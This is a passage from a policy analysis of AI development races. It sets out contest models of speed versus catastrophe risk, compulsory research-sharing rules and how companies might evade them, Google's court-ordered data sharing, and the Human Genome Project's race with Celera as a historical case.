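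The results depend most on the assumed level of danger. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, removing the contest leaves research at 5.2% of compute rather than 0.33%. This lowers the risk to roughly 10%, while a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. Removing the contest first therefore closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 91% under the 75% assumption. If developers already count the full danger of their own research, removing the contest closes only 20% of the gap, down from 39%.

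When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ is consistent with the assumed race. At a 10% risk, V is 0.63% when developers put half their compute into research, which is below the 0.75% hurdle they would face with no contest. They would therefore race past 50% even if a lottery awarded the prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risks of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than estimates that cover every possible future. Someone who rejects that argument has little reason to expect a lower κ to slow developers much.

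The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Spreading the same 75% risk over fewer months makes each month more dangerous, so finishing quickly avoids more risk, and a developer whose rivals choose 50% would rather go much faster or almost stop. The contest still matters in these shorter takeoffs. With κ kept at 0.075, developers facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research, and removing the contest still closes over 90% of the gap.

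Each developer must also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't speed up if a rival pulls ahead. Gan compares only equal developers, so the model can't show whether a small cut in κ would make unequal developers try harder, as a small cut in decisiveness can in a Tullock contest.

### When developers can stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers that respond to each other. Two equal firms advance their technology at the same steady speed. Each decides when to stop for good and sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's market share depends on the gap between their technologies, and γ, which plays the same role as κ, measures how sensitive the share is to that gap. A firm's income also grows with its own technology, whatever its rival does. The danger of a disaster that ends all income rises as the more advanced firm progresses, and no new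 danger arises once both firms have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always stops between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the point at which neither of two level firms would want to go further, even if its rival stood still. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. With the values from one of their examples, the formulas give these levels of technology, in arbitrary units:

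| Sensitivity γ | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 |
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A lower γ always reduces the ceiling. But cutting it from 2 to 1 raises the floor, because a firm far ahead in a very sensitive contest already has almost the whole market and gains little by continuing, while in a less sensitive contest it still has customers to win. A policy that lowers γ therefore limits how far a race can go but doesn't guarantee that it will stop earlier. Even at γ = 0, both firms advance to 1.01, since better technology earns them more whoever is ahead.

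Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a model where two states can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing serves a state's own interest if the state considers a catastrophe costly enough. That cost needn't be as high when winning brings a smaller advantage, and moderate uncertainty about who would win widens the range in which pausing makes sense. A government could try to reduce the winner's advantage, but it can hardly make the technology less predictable. Because states in this unreviewed preprint can only pause or race, the model can't show how much a smaller advantage would slow a race that continues.

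### Giving the loser part of the prize

A government could also leave the odds alone and give the loser something. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two equal players who can each be first to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deployment costs the leader I. With probability q the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise both suffer damage D. The two payoffs are

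Leader: (1 − S)·q·V − (1 − q)·D − I

Follower: S·q·V − (1 − q)·D

The expected damage is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following as soon as V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)·q)

and D doesn't appear in this threshold at all. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe wouldn't deter either player, and uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which a player deploys despite expecting to lose by it, because letting the rival deploy would be worse.

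Suppose I = 1, q = 0.8 and D = 10. If the winner takes everything, each player wants to be first once V exceeds 1.25. But the leader expects a gain only if V is above 3.75, and the two players together gain only if it is above 6.25. Giving the follower 20% raises the first threshold only from 1.25 to 2.1. To bring it up to 6.25, the follower's share has to be

S* = (1 − q)·D / (I + 2(1 − q)·D)

which is 40% in this example. At that share the leader gets only 20 percentage points more of the value than the follower does. The required share approaches half as D grows, so a token payment to the loser would do very little in a dangerous race.

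Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits from AGI. In Gan's model, developers would also slow down if the winner's prize were smaller.

Danger itself can slow developers in Gan's model but not in Tan's. Gan's developers can reduce the overall danger by slowing down, whereas if one of Tan's players holds back, a rival deploys immediately, which is equally dangerous. Tan's assumption suits the last days before a rival's launch, while Gan's suits the preceding years, when a delay leaves more time for safety research.

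Sharing the prize also fails if a player believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose the players in the example split the value equally, but one thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. That player would expect deploying first to avoid damage of 2 on average, at a cost of 1, so it would want to deploy first whatever the AGI was worth. Sharing would also be hard to enforce. Tan assumes that the winner gains dominance in every field, and a winner that powerful could refuse to hand over its rival's share.

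### Where slower and safer part company

In the models so far, a lower κ or a smaller prize reduces both speed and risk, but some policies move them in opposite directions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

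According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can put more into both safety and speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because staying out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that someone else caused.

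Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public project that puts safety first can, in some circumstances, make private firms more cautious, according to UChicago Harris, which reports a similar effect when one firm convincingly commits to going slowly. In the simplest Tullock contest, by contrast, a new contestant raises total effort. Gan's results are less encouraging about commitments to go slowly. With two equal developers, a small slowdown by one leads the other to slow down too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's business, and speed up if it is worth less. A policy that shrinks the prize could therefore weaken the others' response to one developer's slowdown, even though it gives all of them less reason to race.

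More safety work can make a race both faster and less dangerous. If every developer in Gan's model has to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, research rises from 50% to 75%, because developers have less reason to hold back when the race is safer. By the formula for T, the takeoff shortens from 18 months to about 16, but the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Gan uses this case to judge the accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such measures can lower risk without slowing any developer.

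Adding developers can have the opposite result. If each developer adds its own fixed amount of hazard, each may do less research as their number grows, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises at every step from one developer to five.

Delay is also harmful if developers learn nothing from it. In Gan's model without safety learning, each extra month only prolongs the danger of having a powerful AI in use, so racing developers would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that safety research gets the same share of compute throughout. A lower κ would reduce risk much less if developers responded to the less intense race by cutting their safety teams as well.

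## Requiring developers to share research: forms, timing and evasion

The sharing formula treats spillover (φ) as a number that a government can choose. In practice, officials would write a rule setting out what developers must hand over, who receives it, how soon, and what the recipients pay, and φ would depend on those terms.

### What developers hand over, and to whom

Findings, such as a training method that needs half the compute, help any rival that has the chips and staff to apply them. Sharing code saves the rival from rebuilding the method. Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, help the most, because a rival that copies them immediately has the same model. But weights are just as useful to someone planning an attack, and a developer that has released them can't take them back.

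Sharing user data, by contrast, makes a weaker firm's own research more productive, because records of what users typed and clicked are a raw material for research. This mostly levels the contest, which can increase effort.

Published research reaches every rival, including foreign ones. A government could instead limit access to a few licensed developers that pass security checks and share their own work in return. This has the same effect on the contest among those developers as publication, but firms outside the group fall further behind. If only the government receives the research, rivals learn nothing and the odds of winning don't change.

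The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends a much milder duty. Developers would publish how far they have automated AI research and what risks this brings, and Congress would require them to disclose how they manage those risks. Rivals would learn little about methods from this. The think tank also wants the government to protect weights from theft and to help companies counter distillation, in which a firm trains its model on a stronger model's outputs, and both measures would reduce spillover. Publishing their progress might even make developers race faster, since contestants sometimes compete harder when they can see one another's efforts.

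### How soon, and at what price

Findings that reach rivals after a race has ended can't affect who wins it. In Gan's model, growing compute doubles the pace of research every 12 months, so much of the work falls near the end. The table applies that growth to Gan's 18-month takeoff and uses the share of findings that rivals receive in time as φ in the sharing formula. This calculation is only an illustration and is not from Gan's paper.

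| Delay before publication | Findings still private at the end | Spending compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month | 9% | 5% |
| 3 months | 25% | 14% |
| 6 months | 45% | 29% |
| 12 months | 77% | 63% |

These figures overstate how well delayed publication works, because the formula gives full weight to a finding even if a rival receives it only a week before the end. Delay also matters more in a shorter race. If the takeoff lasts nine months, a six-month delay keeps 72% of findings private and leaves spending at 57% of what it would be without sharing.

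The price can undo the slowdown altogether. Suppose each of two equal developers has to pay its rival an amount m for every unit the rival spends on research. A developer then recovers m of each unit it spends, so a unit costs it only 1 − m, and the sharing formula becomes

x = r·V·(1 − φ) / (4(1 + φ)(1 − m))

With r = V = 1 and φ = 0.5, free sharing cuts each developer's spending from 0.25 to 0.083. If the developers pay in proportion to what they receive, so that m is also 0.5, each spends 0.167. Each also benefits from half of the other's work, which brings effective effort back to 0.25, the same as without sharing. This happens at any φ below 1 when m = φ. The developers save money, but progress doesn't slow. Under a rule meant to slow a race, recipients should therefore pay only for copying and sending the research, not for producing it.

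### Making developers publish a share of their work

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week later, lists several ways to slow this research. One is to limit how developers use their compute. At least 70% would have to go to running existing models for outside customers, and at least 25% to outside safety nonprofits or to safety research that the developer must publish. At most 5% could go to private capability research.

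A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments serve both purposes and the developer knows far more about them. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check whether the developer has published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. By default, the developer would publish the code and outputs from all the compute reserved for safety. If it used that compute for capability research, it alone would pay for the work, but its rivals would benefit equally. In the sharing formula, φ is 1 for such work, so an extra unit adds equally to both sides' effective effort and leaves the odds unchanged.

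The reserved share would start at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if developers in effect used all of it on capabilities. With advance approval, developers could withhold some kinds of code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask third-party auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was published. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the share to about 25%.

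The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a developer may keep its best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and that research on less advanced systems may be less useful. Exceptions reduce this problem but weaken the incentive. Suppose a published method works well only with an architecture that the developer has kept secret, so rivals get 40% of the method's benefit. By the sharing formula, the developer then gains 60% of the advantage it would get from secret research.

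Publication also doesn't reward good safety research. The developer has to use the compute anyway, so it could fill its quota with low-effort, repetitive experiments.

The AI Futures Project suggests a competitive alternative in which developers could keep their safety work private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much it could improve the developer's main models.

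To estimate the effect of the full scheme, the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would add as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute. Under Gan's formula, takeoff lasts about 33 months if 5% of compute goes to capability research, 28 months if 10% does, and 18 months at Gan's baseline of 50%. Most of the slowdown would therefore come from the limits on compute. The publication rule mainly stops developers from using safety research to get around those limits.

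### What Google has to share

No government has yet forced competing AI developers to publish their research, but American and European authorities have both ordered Google to share search data, including with AI companies. The American order is the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which followed a ruling that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The European duty comes from the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains what Google must do to comply.

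| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| What Google shares | Details of the web pages in its index, and the user data behind two of its search models | Anonymised queries, clicks, views and rankings |
| Who can receive it | Rivals certified as qualified competitors | Search engines, including chatbots with search, that have at least 50,000 monthly EU users and pass an audit |
| Timing | User data at least twice, with the court to set the number | At least seven days after each search, for up to five years per recipient |
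| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Permitted use | Search, search advertising and generative AI products | Search only, with no training of general-purpose AI models |
| What Google keeps | Algorithms, ranking signals and fine-tuned language models | Algorithms and search technology |

The American judgment also lets rivals show their users Google's results, for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year. The limit falls over five years because the court expects rivals to build their own search engines.

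Google has appealed, arguing that sharing would give competitors its proprietary information and endanger users' privacy (MediaPost, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). In May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal, partly because he expected actual sharing to be delayed, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). The appeal court had still not scheduled a hearing when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) that October. In the brief, the department defends both the data sharing and the inclusion of generative AI products.

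AI companies that get Google's search results could use them for grounding, which means having a chatbot look up current information to make its answers accurate. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the technical committee overseeing the American order told the judge that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking this use.

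In Europe, Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). It began sending out licence agreements on 17 September 2026 and set 16 November for the first data samples (Search Engine Journal, *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe*). But it has challenged the decision and asked an EU court to suspend it in the meantime (CNA, *Google asks EU court to suspend order*). Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a law firm's summary from early November, reports no ruling on either request.

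Both orders are meant to strengthen competition, so their designers tried to keep everyone investing. Google doesn't have to reveal its algorithms, and the European Commission expects it to keep all its incentives to innovate. Recipients lose access after a few years and can't simply copy Google's results, which pushes them to develop their own technology. The orders do far more to even out the contestants than to make the contest less decisive. A government that wanted to slow AI developers would need a rule that covered their latest findings and never expired.

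### What earlier compulsory sharing did to effort

Older cases suggest that sharing past inventions increases research. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents to American companies for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and his co-authors compared later citations of these patents with those of similar patents held by other firms, and found that follow-on invention rose by about 17% in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. It did not rise in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. AT&T's own research shifted towards telecommunications because the settlement kept it out of most other businesses.

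The United States had done something similar in the First World War, when it confiscated German-owned patents and licensed them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena used nearly 130,000 patents to compare chemical fields where firms received licences with those where they didn't. Licensing raised American invention by about 20%, although the effect took years to build up. It doesn't seem to have discouraged the original owners from inventing. In a 2017 study, Jörg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser found that licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany.

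In both cases the government shared work that inventors had already finished, so sharing couldn't reduce the effort they put into it, and free access made the next invention cheaper. The AT&T settlement did let the company charge reasonable fees for later patents. A one-time release of everything that AI developers know today would probably speed up progress too. To discourage effort, a rule has to apply to research that developers haven't done yet.

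The American aircraft patent pool did cover future work. In 1917, under government pressure, manufacturers agreed to license their present and future aircraft patents to one another. They paid $200 for each aircraft, of which $135 went to the Wright company's successor and $40 to Curtiss, until each had received $2 million. The pool ended a legal dispute that was holding up wartime production. But in 1972 the Justice Department sued to break it up, alleging that it had weakened competition in research, and a settlement dissolved it in 1975. As the sharing formula predicts, a manufacturer that has to license its next invention to every competitor has less reason to fund the research behind it.

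In a broader study, Ryan Lampe and Moser examined patent pools in 20 American industries in the 1930s and found that patenting fell by about 14% after firms formed a pool. Sharing may not explain the whole decline, because the firms had chosen to form these pools and some pools may have reduced competition in other ways. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of effort, because firms that share their patents have less reason to apply for them.

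### Does openness leave the leader room to pause?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness could make the last stage of an AI race more dangerous. A developer with a long lead can slow down and test its system without being overtaken. If everyone has the same code and science, developers stay close together, and any that delays for safety may lose the race. Bostrom made an exception for openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, which he thought was probably beneficial. The publication rule for safety compute fits this exception, as long as developers publish little capability research under it.

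Bostrom's argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety, but the leader may prefer to extend its lead or take the prize sooner. Fudenberg and Koh's model still gives the argument some support, because a firm in the model stops earlier when it is far ahead in a very sensitive contest.

Whether a lead makes it easier to pause also depends on how decisive the race is. In Gan's odds formula with two developers and κ at 0.075, a one-month pause lowers a developer's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points if it is level with its rival and by 1.8 points if it is six months ahead, so the lead makes almost no difference. Halving κ would reduce the loss to 0.9 points even without a lead. But if κ is 1, so that being slightly ahead almost guarantees victory, the pause lowers the level developer's chance by 23 points and the leader's by only 0.4.

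Sharing is therefore most dangerous when it brings rivals close together in a race that remains very decisive. Partial or delayed sharing could do this, but complete and immediate publication wouldn't, because in Gan's model it slows developers as much as a common rule does. With complete and immediate publication, a single developer could pause without hurting its odds of winning, but its rivals could continue from everything it had already published.

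The AI Futures Project supports making all AI research public as part of an international agreement, but considers it less desirable for the United States to do so alone.

### How developers could get round a sharing rule

The simplest way to avoid sharing is to delay it. Google has had to comply with the European duty since March 2024, yet effective sharing won't start before January 2027, almost three years later. The American case took more than five years from the first complaint to a final judgment. Gan's entire takeoff lasts 18 months. If developers could fight a sharing rule for this long, it would start after the race was over, so a government would have to draft it, choose auditors and deal with legal challenges in advance. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with trials in which developers publish the work done on 5% to 20% of their compute.

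A developer can also comply with the wording of a rule while sharing something that nobody can use. Google's first European offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique search queries to protect privacy. It also excluded chatbots, and no significant number of rivals accepted it. The July decision requires more useful data, with daily records and locations broken down by small region (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Records still can't include rare terms, and each user must be hidden in a group of at least 1,000, so privacy continues to limit what rivals receive.

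Genuine documents may also be of little use. American chemical firms could legally use the confiscated German patents, but the patents left out much of the practical knowledge needed to apply them, and Du Pont recruited German chemists to provide it. An AI developer could similarly publish a method without the settings that make it work.

The European rules let rivals inspect the data before they buy it. Rivals can get 1,000 rows free, and can pay for an artificial dataset of up to 10 million queries or, after an audit, for 5% of the real data. In AI, an independent team could try to reproduce a sample of published results, and the regulator could refuse to count any the team couldn't reproduce.

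Developers could also move work to where the rule doesn't apply. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, for instance, a company could sell model access to an outside firm that used it to produce training data, and then buy the data back. The compute would count as serving a customer even though it helped improve the company's next model. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. It would also give auditors the same access as employees, and it suggests that protected whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were severe. It offers no similar remedy for continued research into running models more efficiently, which a limit on compute doesn't prevent.

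Even full compliance could change what developers compete on. If they have to share new algorithms but can keep their chips, data centres and customer data to themselves, those assets become better investments than research. A developer may then move money from algorithms into a larger computing cluster, and the race would slow by less than the fall in research budgets suggests.

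## Daily data release in the Human Genome Project's race with Celera

The Human Genome Project published its results every day while it raced Celera Genomics, a company that kept its own results private. The project was a publicly funded international effort, begun in 1990, to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Celera set out to do the same in 1998 and could use everything the project released. Both then worked much faster than the project had planned, which looks like evidence against the prediction that sharing slows a race.

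### What the Bermuda Principles required

In February 1996 some 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to agree on how the project's laboratories would release their data. The US Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* sets out the terms, which covered all human DNA sequence from large centres "funded for the public good". The centres had to put finished sequence in public databases immediately and release partly assembled stretches as soon as possible. Some centres planned to release every stretch longer than 1,000 letters automatically each day. NHGRI, the genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had allowed its grantees six months to release their data. In April 1997 it cut this to 24 hours for stretches of 2,000 letters or more.

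The principles had no legal force and didn't bind companies. They worked because a few funders controlled the money. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to policies that conflicted with daily release. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) notes that a centre that held data back could expect this to count against its next grant application.

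Daily release began among biologists who studied a nematode worm, as a practical way for laboratories to see one another's latest work, coordinate and catch errors early. In the human project it also helped to keep genes from being patented, because a patent requires an invention to be new, and a sequence is no longer new once published. The participants pledged not to seek patents themselves, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. They also wanted to stop any large centre from using its public funding to gain control over the data.

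None of these aims involved slowing anyone down, and the centres still had good reasons to compete with each other. A second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, let a centre reserve a region of the genome for up to a year. The region could be only about three times as large as the amount of sequence the centre had released in the previous year, so releasing more data let a centre reserve more of the genome. One centre's data did little to help another read a different region, so spillover (φ) between the centres' sequencing work was low even though they published all of it.

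### Celera's plan

Celera formed in May 1998 under the scientist Craig Venter and promised to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project was then aiming for 2005.

To sequence the genome, the public project first divided it into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters and mapped where each belonged. It then broke each piece into random fragments, read them, and reassembled the piece by computer. Celera skipped the mapping, broke up the entire genome at once, and relied on software to reassemble it. This saved preparation but made the assembly harder, because human DNA contains many nearly identical stretches.

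Celera planned to make money from subscriptions, licences, its own research and gene patents. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, while universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Academic researchers could use a limited version free for non-commercial work. Venter said some drug companies knew the same data would be public within two years but subscribed because they didn't want to wait.

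Celera also quietly dropped its promise to release data every quarter, according to *The Common Thread* (2002) by John Sulston, who led the project's main British centre. When Celera finally let outsiders see its sequence, it banned them from redistributing it, so a public laboratory that looked at the data risked a lawsuit. Celera used the project's research, but the project got none in return.

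### How the timetables changed

| Date | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starts, with a target of 2005 | – |
| May 1998 | – | Forms, with a target of three years |
| Later in 1998 | Moves its target to 2003 and adds a rough draft, due in 2001 | – |
| February 1999 | Moves the draft to spring 2000 | – |
| June 2000 | Announces its draft | Announces its first assembly |
| February 2001 | Publishes its draft | Publishes its sequence and stops |
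| April 2003 | Declares the sequence complete | – |

The biggest change came in February 1999, when the project had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. At a meeting in Houston, Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project, proposed finishing the draft 18 months early. This required a tenfold increase in output within months. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* that attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 letters a second, enough to cover the genome once every 35 days. Strivens reported in *Life Will Never Be the Same* (2000) that they had 85% of the genome in draft by May.

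The funders also concentrated the work in fewer centres. NIH phased out those that fell short on output or cost, and the five largest took the lead. These five began weekly calls in 1998 to share technical advances, although they had been competing for the same funds only months before. The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its support for Sulston's centre within days of Celera's launch. But extra money explains only part of the speed-up, since the whole project cost less than its planners had expected. By late 2002, finished sequence cost about 9 cents a letter, compared with a target of 25 cents.

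The project also put a rough version of most of the genome into the public domain and corrected it later, rather than waiting for the near-perfect sequence it had first planned. Haste did little lasting harm because anyone could correct errors in the sequence. But an AI developer that cuts safety testing may cause damage that it can't undo.

On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their results together at the White House, after long talks about toning down their public quarrel. Sulston admits that both sides had to adjust their definitions to call the draft complete. The program that assembled the public draft had run successfully for the first time only four days earlier. The two sides also agreed to publish at the same time, and had expected to do so in the same journal, *Science*. But *Science* accepted Celera's restrictions on its data, so the public scientists sent their paper to *Nature*.

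### How much Celera relied on the public data

Celera used about 300 sequencing machines, according to The Scientist's *The Celera paper*, and read the DNA of five people over nine months. On average it read each letter of the genome 5.1 times (5.1-fold coverage). It then added the public project's data, cut into 550-letter pieces, as it explained in *The sequence of the human genome* (2001). This raised coverage to about eightfold, with just over a third of the total coming from the public data.

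In 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. Celera's paper contained no assembly from its own data alone. They also objected to how Celera had cut up the public sequence. The pieces were evenly spaced and each overlapped the next by half, so a computer could easily fit them back together.

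To show this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in different ways and reassembled it. With evenly spaced pieces that covered each letter twice, half of the sequence was in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random pieces and the same coverage, that length fell to about 2,000 letters. Even random pieces with fivefold coverage, similar to Celera's data, gave only 11,000. They concluded that the cut-up data had preserved most of the public project's assembly. Celera had also used the project's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes.

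Within weeks, Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that they had cut up 677,708 short and largely unordered stretches of the project's sequence, not its assembled genome. The order came mainly from Celera's own 27 million reads, made in pairs from fragments of known length. Each pair showed roughly how far apart two bits of sequence lay.

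They also repeated the test on chromosome 22 under more realistic conditions, allowing for errors in the data and including the rest of the genome. Half of the chromosome was then in stretches of at least 20,000 letters, down from 2.5 million in the ideal case. But Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of Celera's published assemblies was a pure example of its method.

In 2003, Waterston, Lander and Sulston again stressed in *More on the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had reported only joint assemblies of its own and public data. Adams, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *The independence of our genome assemblies*, rejecting the claim that its assembly merely refined the public one. Sorin Istrail and colleagues then published an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own reads, in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*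 (2004). It agreed with the nearly complete public sequence on 97% of the order and orientation. Holding (2004) reported in *Celera defends human sequence* that a critic from the public project was not impressed.

The later assembly is good evidence that Celera's reads were enough to order most of the genome without the cut-up public data, but it doesn't show that Celera could have published as complete a sequence as quickly. Both sides accepted that Celera used the public data to add coverage it would otherwise have had to produce or do without, which is the important point for judging the effect of sharing.

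### What happened to research on Celera's genes

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera controlled access to genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Companies needed a licence to develop products from these genes. Each gene became free to use once the public project had sequenced it too. Williams used this change to measure how Celera's terms affected later research.

Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes under its terms. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

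This gap also arose partly because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33.

Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. Scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on a gene while Celera's terms applied, a large effect when the average was only 0.24. Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was freed. Scientists knew less about the later group for years afterwards. The results fit the idea that scientists lost a year of research to the extra year under Celera's terms and never made it up.

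Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and product development at 20% to 30%. Total research on human genes may have fallen by less, because some scientists could have switched from Celera's genes to others. The estimate also does not mean that the world would have been better off without Celera, because if Celera's entry made the public project finish sooner, it also brought forward research on all the other genes.

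This study measures how scientists used the sequence, not how hard the two sides raced to produce it. Like the older cases of compulsory patent licensing, it suggests that free access to finished work encourages follow-on research. A sharing rule for AI could therefore slow the race to one advance but speed up work on the next.

### Why both sides sped up

The project adopted the Bermuda Principles on data sharing two years before Celera was founded, so comparing the project before and after 1998 shows the effect of a new rival rather than the effect of sharing. A contestant without a rival needs almost no effort to win. With an equal rival, the one-way leakage formula gives a total effort of 0.5 when no research leaks and 0.32 when half of the first contestant's research does. Both totals are higher than the effort without a rival, so sharing may have made the race less intense even though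 the project sped up after 1998.

Celera's work gives some support to this. Venter had originally projected tenfold coverage, but Celera stopped at 5.1, about half the sequencing he had described, and still announced a result a year ahead of its promised date. A company in a hurry might have settled for thinner coverage anyway, but the public data made that easier. Finishing dates alone would not show this reduction in effort.

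The public project also shrank Celera's prize, but this gave Celera little reason to slow down. Suppose subscriptions brought in $60 million a year until the same data became public. If Celera finished three years before the public project, it would earn $180 million. If faster public release cut that lead to one year, it would earn $60 million. A month's delay would cost it $5 million in either case. The smaller prize might have kept Celera from entering at all, but once it had paid for its machines, it still gained by hurrying.

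The Human Genome Project's one-sided release lowered Celera's costs without making its lead worthless. If a rule had made Celera publish daily as well, any lead would have lasted a day, and Celera would have had almost nothing to sell.

The public project had its own reason to hurry, because Celera couldn't sell genes that the project published first. Collins and colleagues recall the fear that the human genome might be available only by paid subscription. Because the project released its data daily, finishing a region early limited what Celera could sell. Finishing early would have done far less to limit Celera's sales if the project had waited for journal publication.

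Levelling, which can raise effort, may also have contributed. Celera received years of maps and sequence for free, which made it a stronger rival than a newcomer would normally be. But the project revised its timetable in 1998, before Celera had started sequencing the human genome, so it was reacting to Celera's plan rather than to a rival that had already caught up.

Prestige is a more convincing explanation, since sharing data doesn't divide the credit for being first. In 2000 a scientific society gave both sides an award for sequencing the human genome, although nobody outside Celera and its subscribers could check the company's work. The joint announcement in June did divide the credit, but by then both sides had done most of the work for their drafts. An agreement to tie could have calmed the race only if the two sides had made it much earlier.

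The project's leaders also depended on politicians for money, and they would have found it hard to defend a target of 2005 when a company was promising the same result in 2001. Sulston writes that American members of the project hesitated to withdraw their paper from *Science* because this would have implied criticism of US industry. Their hesitation shows they were sensitive to politics, but it is only indirect evidence that political pressure determined the timetable.

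The project would have sped up somewhat even without Celera. Its planners had always intended to do most of the sequencing late, when it would be cheaper. Leading scientists had called for a faster pace since the mid-1990s, and better machines reached the laboratories in 1999. Still, the new dates followed Celera's launch within months. In *Stable in a Genome of Instability*, an interview with Gitschier, the geneticist Evan Eichler recalls working slowly and methodically, region by region, until Venter's challenge changed the culture in 1998. Better technology made the faster timetable possible, but Celera is the most likely reason the project adopted it when it did.

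### A contestant that wanted its rival to use the data

In the formula for one-way leakage, the side that shares reduces its effort because its work helps a rival win. But the public project wanted companies, including Celera, to use its data, and objected only when Celera restricted access to the result. It also didn't need to recover its costs through sales. A commercial AI developer forced to publish would lose customers to whoever copied its work, so, unlike the public project, it would have a reason to cut research.

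Sequencing the genome also had a fixed endpoint. Once the complete sequence was public, nobody could sell exclusive access to it, and Celera moved on to developing healthcare products. AI developers can keep improving their models after a rival publishes, and each improvement gives them something new to sell.

Because there was only one race, nobody can separate the effect of daily release from the effects of a new rival, better machines and funders who wanted results. A better test would compare similar races with and without compulsory release, or compare several companies before and after a rule required them all to release data.

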